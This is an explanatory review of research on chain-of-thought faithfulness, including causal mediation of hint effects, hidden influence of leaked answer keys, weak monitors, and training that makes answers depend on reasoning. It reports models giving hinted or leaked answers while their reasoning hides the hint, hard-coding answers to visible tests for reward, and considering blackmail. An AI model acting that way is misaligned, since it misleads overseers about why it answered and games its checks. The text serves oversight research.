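Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, measured attention in three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On mathematics problems, the tokens of the final answer attended substantially to the written reasoning and relatively little to the question and instructions. Some heads in the middle layers shifted their attention along the reasoning step by step as the model wrote out its solution. Changing the internal signals of key reasoning tokens could also flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that attention to the question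 was low partly because of length and distance. The models still had to read the question to solve the problem, so low attention from the final answer to a leaked answer in the prompt is weak evidence that a model didn't use it.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, separates the two routes by combining prompts and reasoning from different runs. The prompt either contains the metadata or doesn't, and the model wrote the reasoning either with the metadata or without it. Suppose these are the average probabilities of C:

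| | Reasoning written without metadata | Reasoning written with metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without metadata | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Prompt with metadata | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Write $p(h, r)$ for these probabilities, where $h$ is 1 if the prompt contains the metadata and $r$ is 1 if the model wrote the reasoning with it. The natural direct effect adds the metadata but keeps the old reasoning. The natural indirect effect swaps in the new reasoning but leaves the metadata out:

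$$\text{NDE} = p(1,0) - p(0,0) = 0.60 - 0.20 = 0.40$$

$$\text{NIE} = p(0,1) - p(0,0) = 0.35 - 0.20 = 0.15$$

These add up to 0.55, but the total effect is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. The remaining 0.10 is an interaction:

$$p(1,1) - p(1,0) - p(0,1) + p(0,0) = 0.10$$

The hinted reasoning raises the probability of C by 0.15 on its own and by 0.25 when the metadata is also present. The extra 0.10 is an interaction between the two routes and can't be assigned to either one alone. The share of the total effect that passes through the reasoning is therefore 23% without the interaction and 38% with it.

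The distinction affects the ordinary deletion test. Deleting the metadata and letting the model reason again lowers the probability of C from 0.85 to 0.20, while deleting it but keeping the recorded reasoning lowers the probability only to 0.35. If a hint acted entirely through the reasoning, the second test would find no effect.

"Direct" is also ambiguous here, because reasoning consists of both words and the vectors the model computes at those words. When the model processes the old reasoning with the metadata in the prompt, the words stay the same, but their vectors can encode the leaked letter. The reasoning tokens then act as relay tokens, and the formula above counts their contribution as direct.

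Bürger and colleagues defined the direct effect more narrowly in their diagnosis task. They took reasoning that the model had written without a particular fact and cut it off where the model's preferred answer stopped changing. They then added the fact to the prompt but kept the internal values of the reasoning fixed, so that the fact could affect only the final prediction. This direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the note about thyroxine. Most of the influence therefore seems to have depended on the reasoning, even though the reasoning almost never used either fact openly. Testing only the answer position would have missed most of it.

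### Effects of hints that go unmentioned

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava measured both effects for hints that the reasoning didn't mention. They used three of the standard hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata and black squares. The main experiments covered Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on elementary science and general-knowledge questions. A smaller set of experiments covered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B.

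One question was about the kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model reasoned that the path must be complete, or "closed", which is correct. With a hint in the metadata, it reasoned that the path must be unobstructed and concluded that it must be "open". Every step reads like an ordinary mistake, and nothing in the text indicates that the metadata played a role.

Such reasoning counts as unfaithful under the standard hint test. For the three smaller models, the test flagged about 80% or more of the switched answers in every combination of model, hint and dataset. Among the larger models, the lowest rate was about 65%. The table shows the flagged share for Gemma-3-4B on the ARC-Easy dataset and the general pattern of the mediation results.

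| Hint | Switched answers flagged, Gemma-3-4B | Larger effect in most settings |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1,181 of 1,427 | Varies by model and dataset |
| Metadata | 2,272 of 2,282 | Direct |
| Black squares | 69 of 69 | Indirect |

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three smaller models on every dataset. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that because metadata reveals the answer outright, it encourages a model to justify that answer afterwards, whereas the subtler squares hint acts through the reasoning. Qwen-3-32B was an exception because its indirect effect under metadata was negative. Reasoning it wrote with the metadata present made the hinted answer less likely once the metadata was removed.

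Leaked answer keys resemble the metadata hint most closely, so an investigator has some reason to expect a direct effect. Zaman and Srivastava also ran a simpler test that supports this, replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots and checking whether the answer changed. On OpenbookQA, another of the datasets, Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer in 1 of 471 flagged metadata cases, so it evidently didn't need its reasoning to give the leaked answer. With black squares on the same dataset, Qwen-3-32B changed its answer in 47 of 65 cases.

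An indirect effect is weaker evidence of genuine reasoning than it may appear. Zaman and Srivastava take it to show that the reasoning isn't purely an after-the-fact justification. But the reasoning chains in their published examples usually end by naming an answer, and if the transplanted text included that line, the model could have read the answer from it. A model that immediately settled on the leaked letter, wrote a justification and then stated the letter would also show a large indirect effect.

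They also used a test that changes the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step, then checks whether the model changes the answer it gives without reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the flagged chains they could test contained a step that changed this answer when unlearned. For Gemma-3-4B, the share ranged from zero to 55%. A chain passes if any one of its steps passes, so this test too can show that some of the reasoning matters, but not that the chain gives a fair account of the answer.

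The automated judge was poor at recognising disclosure. On 100 human-labelled examples, its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, which implies that it found 5 of the 16 disclosures people had identified and reported 9 others that weren't there. It agreed with the human labels on 80 examples, whereas always answering "not disclosed" would have matched 84. GPT-4o made only one false report on the same examples but appears to have found just 4 of the 16 disclosures.

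So some of the chains that the judge flagged had disclosed the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and the results changed little. The mediation analysis also seems to have used only such chains, so the judge's errors shouldn't affect it much.

### Is an omission unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the standard hint test doesn't distinguish an incomplete chain of thought from a false one. A chain of thought compresses a computation spread over many layers and positions into a short text that can't list every influence, so it may omit a hint without being false. They also object that the test fixes in advance which influence an explanation must include. In the version published in July 2026, they claim only that the absence of hint words doesn't by itself prove that reasoning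 is unfaithful.

To support this, they sampled 128 answers to each question and asked how likely the model was to disclose the hint at least once in $k$ attempts. If $n$ samples switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those disclose the hint, the estimate for that question is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black squares hints, extra attempts made little difference for the smaller models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness. They also argue that if disclosure were merely random, the curves for different hints would have risen similarly.

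But random disclosure at different rates would produce much the same curves. On ARC-Easy, the judge found disclosure in 17% of Gemma's switched answers with the professor hint and 0.44% with the metadata hint. If each attempt independently had the same chance of disclosure, 16 attempts would include at least one disclosure 95% of the time with the professor hint and 7% with the metadata hint. The rise with $k$ therefore can't show why a chain left the hint out. It also helps little with a recorded answer, which has only one chain to read.

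An auditor can accept the argument about incompleteness and still object to the omission. Bürger and colleagues agree that a chain of thought can't and shouldn't report every detail, but they require it to name the key factors behind the answer. Metadata that raises the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.85 is a key factor. A reader who sees only a physics argument will conclude that the model worked out the answer, which is wrong even if every step of the argument had a real effect.

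Whether written reasoning is faithful is therefore a separate question from whether it is useful to a monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) develops this distinction with two case studies. In one, a monitor correctly identified which answers in a small balanced set had been changed by an authority's hint. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped.

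In the other study, a panel of three language models judged analyses of possible security flaws in code. The panel was given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. On one model's analyses, the panel's exact accuracy was 0.42, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 0.53. A monitor could therefore misjudge a chain of thought that contains all the relevant information.

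### Where in the reasoning a hint acts

A hint could change the reasoning at one decisive step or bias it slightly throughout. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used exam questions from MMLU with a professor's hint that favoured a wrong answer, and found 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then did the following:

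1. Cut the chain off after its first sentence.
2. Place that text in a prompt with the same question but no hint.
3. Let the model continue from there 100 times, and count how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

This traces the hint's indirect effect through the text, because the new prompt never contains the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the chain, without a jump at any one sentence. The model also didn't immediately treat the borrowed reasoning as flawed and backtrack. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. At each step the model chooses which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider, and the hint slightly biases those choices. They found that "Wait", a word that often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

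Part of the rise comes from how the chains were selected. Chains that end in option B will, on average, make B more likely as the model receives more of each chain, even if the model wrote them without a hint. The natural control is a set of unhinted chains that happened to reach the same wrong answer. If their curves looked the same, the experiment would show how this model commits to an answer in general, and the hint would contribute by making such chains more common. The gradual shape of the rise is more informative than the rise itself, because the selection would also have allowed a sudden jump.

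A bias this diffuse would be very hard to locate. In the metadata example, the reasoning alone raises the probability of C by 0.15. If 20 sentences contributed equally, each would add less than one percentage point. Detecting one sentence's contribution at two standard errors would take more than 25,000 continuations from before the sentence and as many from after it. With 100 continuations, the standard error is up to 5 points, so Macar and colleagues could see the overall trend but not the small effect of a typical sentence.

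It may also explain why a search for one responsible component can fail. In their study of authority hints, Li and colleagues ran seven mechanistic analyses, including patching tests. None isolated a compact mechanism, though they caution that one may still exist.

Macar and colleagues also studied how a candidate's name, rather than a planted hint, influenced Qwen3-8B. They asked the model whether to interview the candidate for a mid-level IT job, changing only the name to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Some sentences in the model's reasoning, such as those describing the candidate as overqualified, pushed it towards "no". Differences in which sentences appeared accounted statistically for 77.5% of the gap between Black women and White men, on average across eight résumés, though the mediation was significant for only five of them. This estimate comes from a regression, which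 can't distinguish sentences that change the decision from sentences that only reflect it.

Editing the reasoning by hand can make it seem less influential than it is. In scenarios where models considered blackmail, sentences that the researchers had written or copied from other reasoning chains had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model generated at the same point had much larger effects. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit its reasoning. An investigator who deletes a suspicious sentence should therefore have the model write the replacement, and check that the same idea doesn't return a few sentences later.

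None of this identifies which individual chains a hint has altered. Rerunning the model without the hint, using the same random seed, and checking whether the answer changes does not identify them either. Bürger and colleagues explain that any change to the prompt slightly alters the token probabilities, and one different token can change the rest of the text, even if the model treats the changed words as irrelevant. Two seeds could even produce identical chains with the hint and different answers without it, so one chain would be classified as influenced and the other would not.

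### Measuring the route through the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that don't require a planted hint. They ask whether information from the prompt $P$ reaches the answer $A$ through the chain of thought $C$, and set three requirements:

- Sufficiency: someone who reads the reasoning can predict the answer, so the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
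- Completeness: given the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

One set of measures uses attention knockout. It blocks the answer from reading either the prompt or the reasoning, then measures the change in the answer's distribution. The other set uses gradients. For each token, the gradient's size shows how strongly the answer's probability responds to a tiny change in that token's input vector. Let $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ be the sums of these sizes over the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Then

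$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

A high Grad-DE suggests that the answer depends directly on the prompt, and a high Grad-Nec that it depends on the reasoning.

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B disclosed the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, as expected, but as less faithful on the knockout measure of necessity. A measure has a 50% chance of ranking two models correctly by luck.

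The gradient measures also depend on length, because they add up contributions over tokens. If every token had the same gradient, a prompt of 100 tokens, reasoning of 300 and an answer of 10 would give a Grad-Nec of 0.73. Doubling the length of the reasoning would raise it to 0.85, with no change in how the model used any token. The knockout measure of completeness has a different weakness, because blocking the answer's attention to the prompt doesn't remove the prompt information already in the reasoning tokens' vectors. A leaked letter could still reach the answer through those vectors.

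Written reasoning can score well on all three requirements without disclosing that the model used a leaked answer. Suppose a model takes C from the metadata, writes a false derivation that doesn't mention the metadata, and ends with "so the answer is C". A reader can predict the answer from the reasoning, the prompt adds nothing to that prediction, and changing the last line would probably change the answer.

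### Training the answer to depend on the reasoning

Jia and colleagues also changed how models learn from rewards for correct answers, without changing the responses or the rewards. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning positions contribute directly to the weight update. They also tested three other methods. One blocks the answer's attention to the prompt during the update, another blocks only the learning signal along that route, and the third disturbs the prompt's internal representation.

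They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number. All four methods made the number appear more often. This is a loose measure of disclosure, because reasoning that works out the right answer will contain the number whenever the guess is right. In a better test, they changed the number in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. Ordinary training made the answer depend increasingly on the number in the prompt. With three of the four methods, including CoT Gradient, the number in the reasoning affected the answer about as much as the number in the prompt, or more.

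In a second task, models had to repair faulty code and could earn the reward by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. They learned to do so under every method. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the hard-coding, but with CoT Gradient and two of the other methods it often did.

The hardest test used hints that were absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems, with and without CoT Gradient, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. Both versions followed the hints about equally often and were equally accurate without them. As ordinary training progressed, the reasoning in answers that followed a hint mentioned it less and less. With CoT Gradient, the reasoning in about 90% of such answers came to reflect the hint at least implicitly, and the rate of explicit mentions held steady.
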